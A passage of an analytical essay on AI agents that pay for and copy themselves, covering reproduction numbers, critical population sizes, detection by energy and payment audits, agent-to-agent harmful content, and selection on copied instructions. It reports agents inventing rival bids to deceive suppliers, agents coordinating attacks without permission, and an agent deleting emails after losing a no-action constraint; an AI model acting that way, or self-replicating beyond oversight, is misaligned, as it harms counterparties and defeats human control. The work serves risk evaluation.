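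Gifts and purchases can be hard to tell apart. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that the Stockholm café took in over $4,000 in its first fourteen days, including $952 from a customer who wanted to give away free coffee and $317 from a start-up that wanted a pastry named after it. These were real sales, but the customers were probably paying partly for the novelty of an AI-run café. Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a cryptocurrency wallet, is an extreme case. Qu and colleagues say that most projects of this kind rely on issuing "meme coins", whose value depends on continued attention and on the rules of trading platforms. An evaluator could leave out the opening months and count only customers who return.

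An agent can also commit fraud within ordinary trade. Claude Opus 5 invented rival bids to get better terms from suppliers during its record-setting run in the vending simulation, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). Its final balance therefore overstates what it could have earned honestly. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent seeking steady revenue might drift into illegal work if that paid better, even if its developer never intended this. Training can make this less likely, but they do not expect it to eliminate the risk.

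A process can also lower its costs by stealing computing power. The AI-driven worm described earlier paid nothing for the machines it took over, so its running cost was zero and its break-even ratio is meaningless. An evaluator would instead need to know how quickly such a process loses machines and gains new ones. RepliBench's resource tasks test some of the skills involved in getting money and accounts, but not whether the proceeds cover any costs.

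### Could an energy audit find such a process?

Hossaini proposes a Search for Emergent Agency on the Internet (SEATI), which would look for signs of machine agency in unusual patterns of energy and information flow, much as astronomers look for alien radio signals. Hossaini does not specify what would count as unusual or how to measure it.

The operator of a well-managed data centre could detect a process running on stolen computing power by comparing electricity meter readings with customers' bookings and investigating any server that was busy when nobody had rented it. This would work less well in people's homes. Two million hijacked TV boxes, each drawing three extra watts, would use six megawatts in total, but no household would be likely to notice its share.

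The agent on a rented server would be even harder to find, because it has a booking and pays its bill. Its chips use power to run a model, as they would if a company were using the same model to answer customers' questions. A meter might distinguish a busy server from an idle one, and perhaps one kind of computation from another, but it would not show who is running the model or why. The server would also account for only a hundred-thousandth of the load in a 100-megawatt data centre.

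Uncontrolled agents are harder to find when they are rare. Suppose an audit covers a million servers, ten of which run such agents, and it wrongly flags one ordinary server in a thousand. Investigators would have to check about 1,000 false alarms to find at most ten real cases.

Hossaini is mainly concerned with machines that take energy directly from their surroundings. A robot that charged itself from solar panels would draw no electricity through a power company's meter, so inspectors would need another way to find it.

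Records of payments and server rentals are more promising for detecting software that pays its own costs. Qu and colleagues suggest monitoring for unusual patterns in how automated systems obtain resources. A customer that repeatedly spends its earnings on new servers, then sends each one the same large file, would stand out more in a hosting company's records than on its electricity meter. But a growing business might do the same, so the hosting company would have to find out whether a person was in charge.

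## Population growth: reproduction numbers and critical population size

An agent that covers its costs can still be stopped if a hosting company closes its account, a disk fails or its customers leave. A process that outlasts its individual copies has to replace them at least as fast as it loses them. Similarly, an infection persists only if patients pass it on before they recover, and epidemiologists study this mainly with the reproduction number.

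### The threshold at R = 1

The reproduction number, $R$, is the average number of new working copies that one copy produces before it stops. The loss rate is the share of running copies that stop in a given time. Write $\lambda$ for the number of new copies that each copy makes per day, on average, and $\mu$ for the daily loss rate. With a constant loss rate, copies last $1/\mu$ days on average, so

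$$R = \frac{\lambda}{\mu}.$$

A fleet of $N$ copies gains $\lambda N$ copies a day and loses $\mu N$, which gives

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = (\lambda - \mu)N = \mu(R - 1)N.$$

The fleet grows exponentially if $R$ is above 1 and shrinks exponentially if $R$ is below 1. A growing fleet doubles every $\ln 2/(\lambda - \mu)$ days.

The rented-server agent's surplus of $10 a day pays for a $200 copy every 20 days. If copies last 30 days on average, $R$ is 1.5 and the fleet doubles about every 42 days. If hosting companies close the accounts sooner and copies last 15 days on average, $R$ is 0.75 and the fleet halves about every 42 days.

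A copy accumulates $300 in 30 days, enough for one and a half new copies, but only $150 in 15 days, which does not pay for one. Its income is 1.25 times its running cost in both cases, so an agent can more than cover its running costs and still belong to a lineage that is dying out.

| Situation | Time to afford a copy | Average life | $R$ | Fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 days | 30 days | 1.5 | Doubles every 42 days |
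| Hosts close accounts sooner | 20 days | 15 days | 0.75 | Halves every 42 days |
| The developer takes half the surplus | 40 days | 30 days | 0.75 | Halves every 83 days |
| Running costs fall from $40 to $35 a day | 13 days | 30 days | 2.25 | Doubles every 17 days |

The agent has the same abilities in every row, so it would get the same score on any test of replication skills. The rows differ only in the behaviour of hosting companies, the developer's share and the price of servers.

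A fleet below the threshold can still last a long time. With an $R$ of 0.75 and an average life of 15 days, 1,000 copies would take more than a year to dwindle to one.

As *Intrinsic and realized generation intervals in infectious-disease transmission* explains, $R$ measures spread per generation, so the speed of growth also depends on the time between generations. An agent that made a copy every two days and lasted three would also have an $R$ of 1.5, but its numbers would double about every four days. People would have a tenth of the time to stop it.

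### Why a growing line can die out

An $R$ above 1 makes growth possible but doesn't guarantee it. *Predicting Rift Valley Fever Inter-epidemic Activities and Outbreak Patterns* points out that an infection can disappear by chance soon after it arrives, while cases are few. A single copy of an agent could also disappear by chance.

Assume that the chances of copying and of stopping are the same every day. With an average life of 30 days and one new copy per 20 days, the next thing to happen to a copy is that it stops, with probability 0.4, or makes another copy, with probability 0.6. After it makes one there are two copies, and both lines have to die out for the whole line to end. The probability of dying out, $x$, therefore satisfies

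$$x = 0.4 + 0.6x^2.$$

The relevant solution is $x = 2/3$, which is $1/R$. *Stochastic Epidemics in Growing Populations* derives the same general result for infections, where the chance that an outbreak dies out equals the loss rate divided by the rate of new infections.

A line started by a single copy therefore has a two-in-three chance of dying out, usually early. By day 42, the average across all lines has doubled to two copies, but half the lines have died out and the surviving ones average four copies. An evaluator who started one copy in a sandbox and saw its line die out would learn little about whether $R$ was above 1.

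Starting with more copies makes extinction much less likely. Twenty copies go extinct only if all twenty lines fail, which has a probability of $(2/3)^{20}$, or about 0.0003. This assumes the lines are independent, as *Will an outbreak exceed available resources for control?* does for infections. But copies of an agent often share a host, an account or a software flaw. If the host had a one-in-ten chance of finding and removing all twenty copies at once, the risk of extinction would be at least 0.1, more than 300 times as high.

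Constant daily chances also suit the rented-server agent's budget badly, because they allow a copy to reproduce on its third day. An agent that saves exactly $10 a day cannot afford a $200 copy until day 20. It makes another on day 40 if it is still running, and so on. If the chance of stopping stays constant and the average life is 30 days, then

$$R = e^{-20/30} + e^{-40/30} + e^{-60/30} + \cdots \approx 1.06.$$

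The fleet now takes about 520 days to double. A line descended from one copy has a 95% chance of dying out, and the lines from twenty copies have about a one-in-three chance of all dying out.

The difference arises because a copy that stops partway to its next $200 loses what it has saved. If the copies pooled their money in one wallet, those savings would remain available to the others, and $R$ would return to about 1.5.

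If every copy takes the same fixed time to make another and has the same chance of stopping in any hour, $R$ is above 1 only if more than half of all copies last long enough to make their first copy. A model running on hijacked TV boxes would need an estimated 71 to 150 hours to set up each new installation, so the number of installations would grow only if more than half of them kept running that long. Some would be stopped by owners unplugging or resetting their boxes.

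To measure $R$ directly, an evaluator would have to follow many copies for their whole lifetimes. If the true value were 1.5 and each copy's daily chances of replicating and of ceasing to run were constant, following 60 copies would give a margin of error of about 0.5, barely small enough to tell whether $R$ was above 1.

### The strong Allee effect

The discussion so far has left out any effect of the number of copies on each copy's prospects. In nature, population size often affects an individual's prospects. In 1932, the ecologists Warder Allee and Edith Bowen found that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone. Animals in sparse populations may also struggle to find mates.

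Ecologists call this pattern, in which individuals do better as their numbers rise, an Allee effect. *Estimating Allee Dynamics before They Can Be Observed* distinguishes weak and strong forms. In the weak form, a small population grows more slowly than a large one. In the strong form, a population shrinks below a critical size and grows above it.

Limited enforcement could produce a strong Allee effect in a fleet of agents. With constant daily chances and an $R$ of 1.5, a fleet of $N$ copies of the rented-server agent would gain $N/60$ copies a day after ordinary losses. If a team of investigators could shut down ten copies a day, the fleet would shrink if it had fewer than 600 copies and grow if it had more.

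*Pushed beyond the brink* (Roth and Schreiber, 2014) cites an example in which insects destroyed up to 90% of the acorns in small oak crops but as little as 30% in large ones, because the large crops had more acorns than the insects could eat.

A critical size can also help people trying to end a process. Those eradicating a pest with a strong Allee effect may only need to push its numbers below the threshold, after which the remaining population tends to die out. In the example above, if investigators could remove somewhat more than 100 of the 700 copies at once, their ordinary work would be enough to eliminate the rest.

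### A model of collaborating agents

In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka (October 2026) proposed collaboration among the agents themselves as a different source of a strong Allee effect. They consider a population of agents that break into computers and use them to run more agents. If larger groups are better at this, a group could start to grow simply because somebody deployed more agents.

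They first define the unit to be counted as an active AI system that can help add further units. Copying weights or taking over a machine raises the count only if it leads to another such system. A controlling agent and its subagents count as one unit when they act as one system. The population can also grow by recruiting AI systems that are already running, so it is broader than the fleets of copies discussed above.

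In the version without collaboration, every unit makes its own attempt to add others. The model uses four quantities:

- $\tau$, the average length of an attempt
- $q$, the probability that one unit's attempt succeeds
- $\kappa$, the average number of units that a success adds for each unit taking part
- $\mu$, the share of existing units that the population loses during one attempt

The population then changes according to

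$$\tau\frac{dN}{dt} = N(\kappa q - \mu).$$

The population grows if $q$ is greater than $\mu/\kappa$. Each unit adds $\kappa q$ others per attempt and lasts for $1/\mu$ attempts on average, so this is again the threshold at $R = 1$. The threshold doesn't depend on the number of units, because doubling that number doubles both gains and losses.

In the last step of Palisade Research's chain replication test, 6% of the attempts that did not end in a refusal produced a copy. If each success adds one copy, a copy would have to make about 17 such attempts, on average, before it stopped to reach the threshold of $R = 1$. If refusals count as failures, it would have to make about 75 attempts.

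With collaboration, all $N$ units work on one shared attempt, whose probability of success $p(N)$ depends on the size of the group:

$$\tau\frac{dN}{dt} = N\,[\kappa\, p(N) - \mu].$$

The population now grows when $p(N)$ exceeds $p_{\text{crit}} = \mu/\kappa$. If $p(N)$ is below that threshold for small populations and above it for large ones, the population has a critical size.

To work out how $p(N)$ rises, Crawley and Tanaka treat an attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible actions. Searching one level deeper multiplies the number of paths, so the work grows exponentially with depth. They assume that each small increase in depth solves the same fraction of the cases that remain unsolved. They also assume that units mostly search different branches and share what they find, so that a group twice the size does twice the useful work. The result is

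$$p(N) = 1 - (1 - p_{\text{ref}})\left(\frac{N}{N_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{-\beta}.$$

Here $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the success rate in a test with $N_{\text{ref}}$ agents, and $\beta$ is the collaboration gain, which measures how much a larger group helps. Doubling the group multiplies its chance of failure by $2^{-\beta}$. At the critical population, $N_{\text{crit}}$, the success rate is exactly $p_{\text{crit}}$, so

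$$\left(\frac{N_{\text{crit}}}{N_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{\beta} = \frac{1 - p_{\text{ref}}}{1 - p_{\text{crit}}}.$$

To find $N_{\text{crit}}$, we raise the right-hand side to the power $1/\beta$ and multiply by the number of agents tested.

In their example, a laboratory tests 16 agents and finds a success rate of 0.10, while growth requires 0.20. With a collaboration gain of 0.035,

$$N_{\text{crit}} = 16\left(\frac{0.90}{0.80}\right)^{1/0.035} \approx 463.$$

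At this gain, doubling the group cuts its chance of failure by only 2.4%. But a group of 16 agents reaches 463 in fewer than five doublings, and every group tested in the laboratory would have declined.

The exponent $1/\beta$ makes the answer very sensitive to the inputs. The table changes one input at a time.

| Change to the example | Critical population |
|---|---|
| None | 463 |
| Collaboration gain doubles to 0.070 | 86 |
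| Collaboration gain falls to 0.025 | 1,780 |
| Success rate with 16 agents rises to 0.15 | 90 |
| Success rate needed for growth rises to 0.30 | 21,000 |

If people shut down agents 50% faster, the last row would apply, and the critical population would become about 45 times as large without any change in the agents.

In this model, $R$ also rises gradually with population size, so passing the critical size is less abrupt than a "takeoff". $R$ is $p(N)$ divided by $p_{\text{crit}}$, which is 0.5 for 16 agents, 1 for 463 and only about 1.4 for 10,000.

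### When one attempt decides everything

Crawley and Tanaka's equation uses averages, which can mislead when a whole group shares one attempt. Suppose a success adds one unit for every existing unit and the group loses 20% of its units in every attempt, which fits the example's required success rate of 0.20. At the critical size of 463, the group then grows by 80% one time in five and shrinks by 20% the other four times.

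The average change is zero only because a few lucky groups become very large. The typical group shrinks. After five attempts with one success, it is at $0.8^4 \times 1.8$, or about 74%, of its original size.

Roth and Schreiber proved that when random events affect a whole population at once, its long-term prospects depend on the geometric mean of its growth, which accounts for this compounding. By that standard, the group in this example would tend to grow only above about 7,800 units. If each attempt added and removed a tenth as many units, the changes would be less abrupt and the threshold would be about 620.

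Chance can also push a small group above the threshold. In Roth and Schreiber's simulations of a species whose members have trouble finding mates, greater random variation made small populations more likely to persist, because a few good years could raise them above the critical size. In the AI example, two early successes in a row would take 200 units to about 650. A threshold such as 463 therefore doesn't reliably separate safe deployments from unsafe ones, even if all the inputs are right.

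### Which inputs researchers have measured

The example's inputs are mostly illustrative. Crawley and Tanaka say that they are not trying to make precise predictions and that their model does not establish whether any current population is near a threshold.

| Input | Value in the example | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate with 16 agents | 0.10 | None for groups trying to add units |
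| Losses divided by additions, $\mu/\kappa$ | 0.20 | None for either quantity |
| Collaboration gain, $\beta$ | 0.035 | 0.025 to 0.069 on a different security task |

The gains come from OpenAI's published results for GPT-5.6 Sol on SEC-Bench Pro, which tests whether agents can write working attacks for known software flaws. OpenAI reported success rates for 1, 4 and 16 agents at five levels of reasoning effort. Crawley and Tanaka fitted a curve to the three points at each level, but they warn that many other curves would fit just as well and give different results for larger groups.

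If the other inputs stayed the same, this range of gains would put the critical population between 88 and 1,780. On BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, the fitted gains of 0.113 to 0.328 would give a critical population of 23 to 45. An evaluator would therefore have to measure the gain directly on the task of adding units.

There is better evidence that larger groups of agents do more in general. Crawley and Tanaka cite a study in which success at reproducing software rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of agents, up to 1,024. In the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, agents also collaborated without permission, using a message board to share security flaws and coordinate attacks on other companies' systems. That is evidence for one part of the model, but it does not show a population growing by itself.

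The largest gap is in scale. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, but its published results for groups on security tasks stop at 16 agents. Crawley and Tanaka want developers to close this gap through population pacing and ecological red teaming. Population pacing means gradually deploying larger groups in controlled environments while measuring how their abilities change. Ecological red teaming studies whether a population could take off.

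The shape of the curve matters as well as the gain. Larger groups may duplicate work or spend more time coordinating. Crawley and Tanaka tried three alternatives to the assumption that useful work is proportional to the number of units, keeping the gain at 0.035:

- **Each extra unit adds less.** If work rises with $N^{0.72}$, the critical population is about 1,714.
- **The work levels off.** If a shared bottleneck limits it, starting at around 1,500 units, the critical population is about 550. But if the gain is below about 0.026, no population grows at all.
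- **Crowding reduces the total.** If the work peaks at 1,500 units and then falls, only populations between about 761 and 2,610 grow. Larger ones shrink back towards 2,610.

The lowest gain fitted to the security test, 0.025, is just below the minimum needed for growth when work levels off. The available measurements are therefore compatible with a critical population of under a hundred, but also with no population being large enough to grow.

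### Harmful content that spreads between agents

Researchers have also estimated reproduction numbers for harmful content that passes from one AI agent to another. In these studies, $R$ measures growth in the number of infected agents. Each agent already exists and runs on hardware that its owner pays for, so an infection creates no new copy of a model and needs no income. A high $R$ for such content is therefore weak evidence that an agent could replicate and support itself.

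The available figures also cover different periods. In *AgentWorm* (March 2026), Zhang, Wei and colleagues tested content of this kind on five models in 2,250 trials. The content took hold in another agent, took effect there and was passed on in 40% to 84% of trials, depending on the model. They multiplied these rates by an assumed five contacts per interaction cycle to get "$R_0$" values of 2.00 to 4.20.

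Those values are new infections per cycle. Epidemiologists define $R_0$ as the average number of new infections one case causes over its entire course, in a population where everyone else is still susceptible. Zhang and colleagues assume that owners clean up 5% of infected agents per cycle, so an infection lasts about 20 cycles on average. They also calculate a ratio of infection to recovery of 21 to 32, which is closer to the usual meaning of $R_0$.

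Mixing up the two measures changes the threshold. If each agent caused one new infection every two cycles, the value per cycle would be only 0.5, which is below 1, yet each agent would still infect about ten others before its owner cleaned it up. The paper also says that any $R_0$ above 1 guarantees a self-sustaining outbreak, but even with a true $R_0$ above 1, the first infections could end by chance.

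Zhang and colleagues projected that about 95% or more of 40,000 agents would end up infected. If owners cleaned up half the infected agents every cycle, the share would still be 37% to 58%. These projections assume that every agent is equally likely to meet every other. The success rates came from an isolated test system. Zhang and colleagues expect slower spread in practice, partly because people might notice and step in.

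One isolation setting already available in the agents' software reduced the success rate to zero, and therefore the reproduction number too. None of the 82 public configuration files that the researchers could analyse had this setting switched on.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (September 2026) comes closer to the standard definition. The researchers simulated networks of 30 AI assistants whose users exchanged files, and traced which assistant had infected which. They ran each of four models in three networks. The table lists their results with the other figures.

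| Source | What multiplies | Reproduction number | Period it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Infected agents | 2.00 to 4.20 | One cycle |
| Zhang and colleagues | Infected agents | 21 to 32 | A whole infection, with 5% cleaned up per cycle |
| *Share-Borne AI Virus*, early infections | Infected agents | 1.32 to 2.12 | From infection to the end of the run |
| *Share-Borne AI Virus*, later infections | Infected agents | 0.41 to 0.94 | From infection to the end of the run |
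| Rented-server agent | New copies | 0.75 or 1.5 | A copy's whole life |

The early figures cover agents infected in the first 15 of up to 60 time steps, and each is based on only 19 to 30 infections. The highest average is 2.12, for Kimi-K2.6, but it would be about 1.4 without one assistant that infected 19 others.

The reproduction number later fell below 1 because most assistants were already infected and those infected late had less time to infect others. The decline does not show that the content had become less infectious or that anyone had brought it under control.

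Counting infected agents can also miss infected files that keep such a process going. One such file kept infecting new readers for 41 time steps. Resetting the assistant that wrote it would have reduced the number of infected agents by one but left the file in circulation.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is weaker. *Mind Viruses* (2026) started with 1.4 million posts collected up to March 2026 from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found several groups of posts that looked like content spreading from agent to agent. However, one or a few agents had written most of the posts in each group. Many posts by one agent do not imply an $R$ above 1, because they all come from a single source.

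### Limited work, changing defences and uneven spread

Exponential growth cannot continue once agents compete for the same resources. Suppose customers will pay the rented-server agents a total of $5,000 a day. The first 100 copies can earn their full $50 each. With 107 copies, each earns about $46.70, which leaves a surplus of $6.70 a day, so a copy must save for 30 days instead of 20 to fund a new one. Copies last 30 days on average, so $R$ falls to 1 and growth stops.

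At that point the fleet can still replace its losses for as long as the customers keep paying, so a process can be self-sustaining without growing. The simulated EternalSeedBox fleet did this, levelling off at between 40 and 80 servers on a continuing income. An evaluator who looked only for rapid growth would miss such a process.

*When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) includes both levelling off and critical sizes in a single formula for machines that build more machines. It starts with the ratio of production to retirement, $\Pi$, and multiplies it by a factor that depends on the existing stock of machines, $a$:

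$$\mathcal{P}(a) = \Pi e^{Ka}.$$

The stock grows when $\mathcal{P}(a)$ is above 1. If existing machines make production easier, $K$ is positive, and a stock with $\Pi$ below 1 grows only once it exceeds $-\ln\Pi/K$. If they make production harder, $K$ is negative, and a stock with $\Pi$ above 1 stops growing when it reaches $-\ln\Pi/K$. For software agents, $K$ might well be positive in a small population that gains from sharing discoveries and negative in a large one that has run out of customers, so an estimate of $K$ at one population size would not hold at another.

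Defences also change as the population grows. Crawley and Tanaka assume that the share of units lost per attempt stays constant, but note that larger populations might be easier to detect. A hosting company might overlook one odd account but investigate fifty similar ones. If it found a feature they all shared, it could close them together, and a loss rate measured the week before would no longer predict losses. With the fixed team of investigators described earlier, each copy instead becomes safer as the fleet grows. Which effect is stronger depends on how quickly people can increase their capacity to investigate.

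Averages also hide large differences between individuals. In the 30-assistant networks, 53% of infected assistants infected nobody, while the 20% that infected the most others caused 69% of the infections. Epidemiologists describe such differences with a dispersion parameter, $k$. *Superspreading events in the transmission dynamics of SARS-CoV-2* explains that a small $k$ means most cases infect few people or none and a few infect many.

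Uneven spread makes a line more likely to die out by chance. If a copy's daily chances of copying itself and of stopping are constant, $k$ is 1, and a single copy's line has a two-thirds chance of dying out when $R$ is 1.5. With a $k$ of 0.37, the lowest value in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, that chance rises to 81%. For twenty copies, the chance that every line dies out rises from 0.03% to about 1.4%.

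Uneven reproduction also makes $R$ easy to underestimate. If one rented-server agent in a hundred finds a rich client and pays for 100 new copies, while the others average half a copy each, $R$ is about 1.5 and a large fleet would grow. But an evaluator who followed 30 agents would have a 74% chance of seeing none that found a rich client, and would then probably estimate $R$ at about 0.5.

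## Copying errors, variation and adaptation

A growing fleet of copies may start to shrink if a hosting company changes its sign-up form and they cannot adjust. To last for years in a changing environment, a process therefore probably needs some way to adapt, which a conventional worm lacks.

A population of self-copying AI agents can adapt to a new problem in two ways. An agent can solve the problem itself, for example by reading a new form and filling it in. The population can also change over generations. Copies differ, new copies inherit the differences, and copies with useful differences leave more descendants. This is Darwinian evolution, and it can happen even if no single copy learns anything.

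Learning and evolution are largely separate in animals, because offspring do not inherit what their parents learned, but they mix in AI agents. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* describes agents that run on OpenClaw, open-source software that keeps an agent's identity and memory in text files. The agents install tools, fix bugs and write down what they learn, so anyone who copies the files also copies the lessons. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calls such inheritance Lamarckian, after the naturalist who thought that offspring inherit traits their parents acquire.

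### Eigen's error threshold

Inheritance works only if copying is accurate enough. In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen showed that copying errors limit the length of the message that selection can maintain.

Suppose a message has $N$ symbols and each is copied correctly with probability $q$. A whole copy is then intact with probability $q^N$. Suppose also that intact messages leave $\sigma$ times as many copies as damaged ones. The intact version holds its place in the population only if $\sigma q^N > 1$, so the longest message that selection can maintain is

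$$N_{\max} = \frac{\ln \sigma}{-\ln q} \approx \frac{\ln \sigma}{1-q}.$$

*Lethal Mutants and Truncated Selection Together Solve a Paradox* derives this limit for the simple case in which one sequence is best, all others are equally inferior, and errors almost never restore the original. The limit depends much more on copying accuracy than on the best sequence's advantage, $\sigma$. Halving the error rate doubles it, but doubling $\sigma$ from 5 to 10 raises it by only 43%.

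The limit hardly matters for weights. A model with 27 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 432 billion bits. With a $\sigma$ of 5, errors would become a problem only if more than about one bit in 270 billion were copied incorrectly. An agent can also compare the checksums of the original and the copy, and copy the file again if they differ. A checksum is a short number calculated from a file that almost certainly changes if the file does.

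But perfect copying also produces no variation for selection to act on. Copied weights stay the same unless someone, possibly the agent, trains them further. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) treats training as the development of an individual model, and selection as acting among lineages of models that pass on their weights or behaviour to successors. People currently do most of this selection.

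Suppose instead that each agent rewrites a 500-word instruction file for the next, each word has a 0.5% chance of a damaging error, and $\sigma$ is again 5. The limit is then $\ln 5/0.005$, or about 322 words, so selection cannot maintain the file. Only 8% of copies are intact, and a fivefold advantage does not make up for losing the other 92%. The agents could solve this by cutting the error rate to about 0.3% or by using an ordinary file-copying command.

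The calculation counts only damaging errors. *Phenotypic error threshold; additivity and epistasis in RNA evolution* accounts for harmless ones by replacing $q$ with $q + (1-q)\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the share of errors that are harmless. If the 0.5% rate covered all errors and 60% of them were harmless, the limit would rise to about 800 words and the file would survive.

A fleet that exceeds the limit loses its original instructions, and it may or may not die out as a result. If intact copies had a reproduction number of 7.5 and damaged ones 1.5, the fleet would keep growing without those instructions. If the figures were 1.5 and 0.3, it would die out.

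### Evolution in simple programs

Researchers have watched computer programs evolve for decades. In Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray built around 1990, short programs competed for memory and processor time. According to *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025), these programs diversified into forms that included parasites and symbionts. Avida, a later system, gives programs more running time if they also perform useful calculations. Both systems started with a hand-written replicator, so they show how replicators can change but not how they might arise.

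In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) started without a self-replicator. They generated 131,072 programs, each made of 64 random bytes in a very simple language. The computer repeatedly joined two programs, ran the result and split it again. Programs could overwrite themselves and each other, and nothing explicitly rewarded copying. Self-replicators still took over within 16,000 rounds in 40% of 1,000 runs, and about as often when the researchers switched off random mutation. The researchers concluded that replicators arose mainly because programs modified themselves and one another.

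Members of the same Google team have since qualified that conclusion. The 2024 experiment detected replicators only after they had spread. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, instead tested programs individually. They ran each one for five generations, each time beside random bytes, and checked how much of it survived.

| How the programs arose | Programs tested before the first replicator, on average |
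|---|---|
| Interaction between programs | 5 million |
| Random bytes, all equally likely | 29 million |
| Random bytes, with a mix chosen to favour replicators | 94,000 |

Random search with a suitable mix of bytes therefore found a replicator about fifty times faster than interaction did, but interaction was still necessary for the replicator to spread.

This is weak evidence about AI agents, because the replicators were tiny. In another language, SUBLEQ, the shortest replicator that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues could write was 60 bytes long, and none arose by chance. An agent with gigabytes of weights is very unlikely to arise that way, but it doesn't have to, because people are already building agents.

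Whether a replicator spreads and survives once it exists is more relevant. When Agüera y Arcas and colleagues added one working replicator to a random mixture, it took over within 128 rounds only 22% of the time. They also describe an earlier system, Coreworld, in which a more complex replicator went extinct because its own copying mechanism caused mutations.

### How faithfully instructions pass between agents

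Language-model agents can inherit much more complicated instructions than these programs. *Personality Self-Replicators*, a 2026 essay, estimates that the files that distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another total about 50 kilobytes. An agent could copy them in about a second and run the copy on a company's hosted model. An agent can introduce a mutation just by adding a line to its own files.

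People can also spread such text. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025) describes AI personas that encouraged users to share "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out similar personas in other conversations. *Persona Parasitology* argues that what replicates is the pattern of text and ideas, and that the persona is more like a symptom. A friendly persona could therefore belong to a pattern that harms its users as it spreads. The essay predicts that strains will specialise in different ways of spreading, and says that personas still looking uniform in late 2026 would be evidence against strong selection.

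Text changes when models pass it on in their own words. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) found that longer chains of repeated translation caused more distortion, though less random output and stricter instructions reduced it. Instructions can make transmission look more reliable than it is. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) repeated an experiment in which agents passed on a rumour, and found that accuracy fell much faster without an instruction to be accurate.

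The errors are also biased. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) found in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* that texts passed from model to model drifted towards particular levels of properties such as toxicity and positivity. Eigen's formula assumes that errors are independent and almost never reversed, so it may give misleading results here. A model might restore a damaged instruction that resembles what it would have written anyway, but quickly lose an unusual one.

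A text can keep spreading after its original message is lost. In *Mind Viruses*, researchers passed ideas along chains of up to ten agents, wiping each agent's conversation between sessions so that only its files remained. Some texts spread just as well after their original idea had faded, partly because agents merged it with the identity files they already had. When the researchers selected for texts that kept their meaning, some of the successful versions included requests for word-for-word copying, so selection had improved the accuracy of inheritance.

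Instructions can disappear even when no agent makes a copy, because an agent may replace its long history with a summary to save space. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) describes a user who told an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act without approval. After summarising its history, the agent deleted emails anyway. In one set of tests, at most 28.6% of such side constraints survived summarisation.

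Selection among copies would not restore these rules. It preserves instructions that help copies last or multiply, and a rule about asking permission probably slows them down. If so, $\sigma$ is less than 1, and once some copies had lost the rule, they would tend to replace the others even if all later copying were perfect.

### The same file on a different model

A perfectly copied file can still produce different behaviour. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave three models the same persona and memories, which described an assistant that follows rules under pressure. They then tested whether the agents followed workplace rules when someone pushed back.

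| Model | Promised to comply | Complied under pressure | Effect of the persona and memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-31B | 100% | 97.1% | +5.8 points |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 94.5% | +1.2 points |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 100% | 93.8% | −0.2 points |

Only the effect on Gemma was statistically significant. Compliance differed significantly in two of the three pairs of models, although one of those differences, 2.5 points, was barely distinguishable from zero. Every model promised to comply, so asking the agents would not have revealed any of these small differences. To find out whether a trait is inherited, an evaluator therefore has to test how the copies behave.

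A persona can also pass into a model's weights through training. In *persona self replication experiment*, posted in April 2026, a persona running on GPT-4o specified what a successor should preserve. Claude Sonnet 4.5 turned this into a plan and helped generate 50 training conversations, which the researchers used to train an unmodified GPT-4o. Without any prompt, the trained model preferred the persona to six alternatives by an average of 1.38 points, compared with −1.08 before training. The same training raised a Llama model's score only from 0.25 to 0.42.

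The researchers also asked the original persona to tell its own answers from its offspring's. It chose correctly in 29 of 50 pairs, no better than chance. But 50 pairs are too few to establish that the two were alike, since the true rate could be from about 44% to 71%. The offspring also had the persona's prompt in that test. When the offspring answered without the prompt, the original chose correctly in 49 of 50 pairs, so the copied text accounted for much of the resemblance.

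### Selection without anyone planning it

Evolution requires these inherited differences to affect how many copies survive or multiply. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) tested this with populations of 20 agents that answered arithmetic questions. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their instructions. When an agent went bankrupt, the software replaced it with a new one, which received a rewritten version of the instructions used by one of the five most profitable survivors. The agents did not know the payment rules and had no memory or feedback.

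One market fined agents for wrong answers and another charged them for each token they wrote. In a third condition, which had no money, the software removed agents and chose parents at random. The table gives averages over ten runs of 25 rounds.

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round | Founding lines left out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 5.1 |
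| Charges for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.3 |
| Random removal | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 6.7 |

Charging for tokens sharply reduced accuracy in a market that did not penalise wrong answers. Agents instructed to write less also reasoned less. Selection can therefore change behaviour that nobody rewarded or penalised, and an evaluator would have to look for such side effects.

Accuracy also seemed to rise in the random condition, though the rise was not statistically significant. The model that rewrote the instructions may have tended to add advice about working carefully. Without the random condition, any improvement from this tendency could have been mistaken for an effect of selection.

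Pilgrim and colleagues present their experiment as evidence in a previously mostly theoretical dispute. In 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned that evolvable AI could cause a new major transition in evolution. The philosopher Maarten Boudry replied that such AI was "domesticated, not feral" and not yet a Darwinian threat. The experiment shows that selection can work on agents' instructions, but it partly supports Boudry's description because the researchers' software did all the removing, rewriting and replacing, so the population was not maintaining itself.

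### What an evaluator could measure

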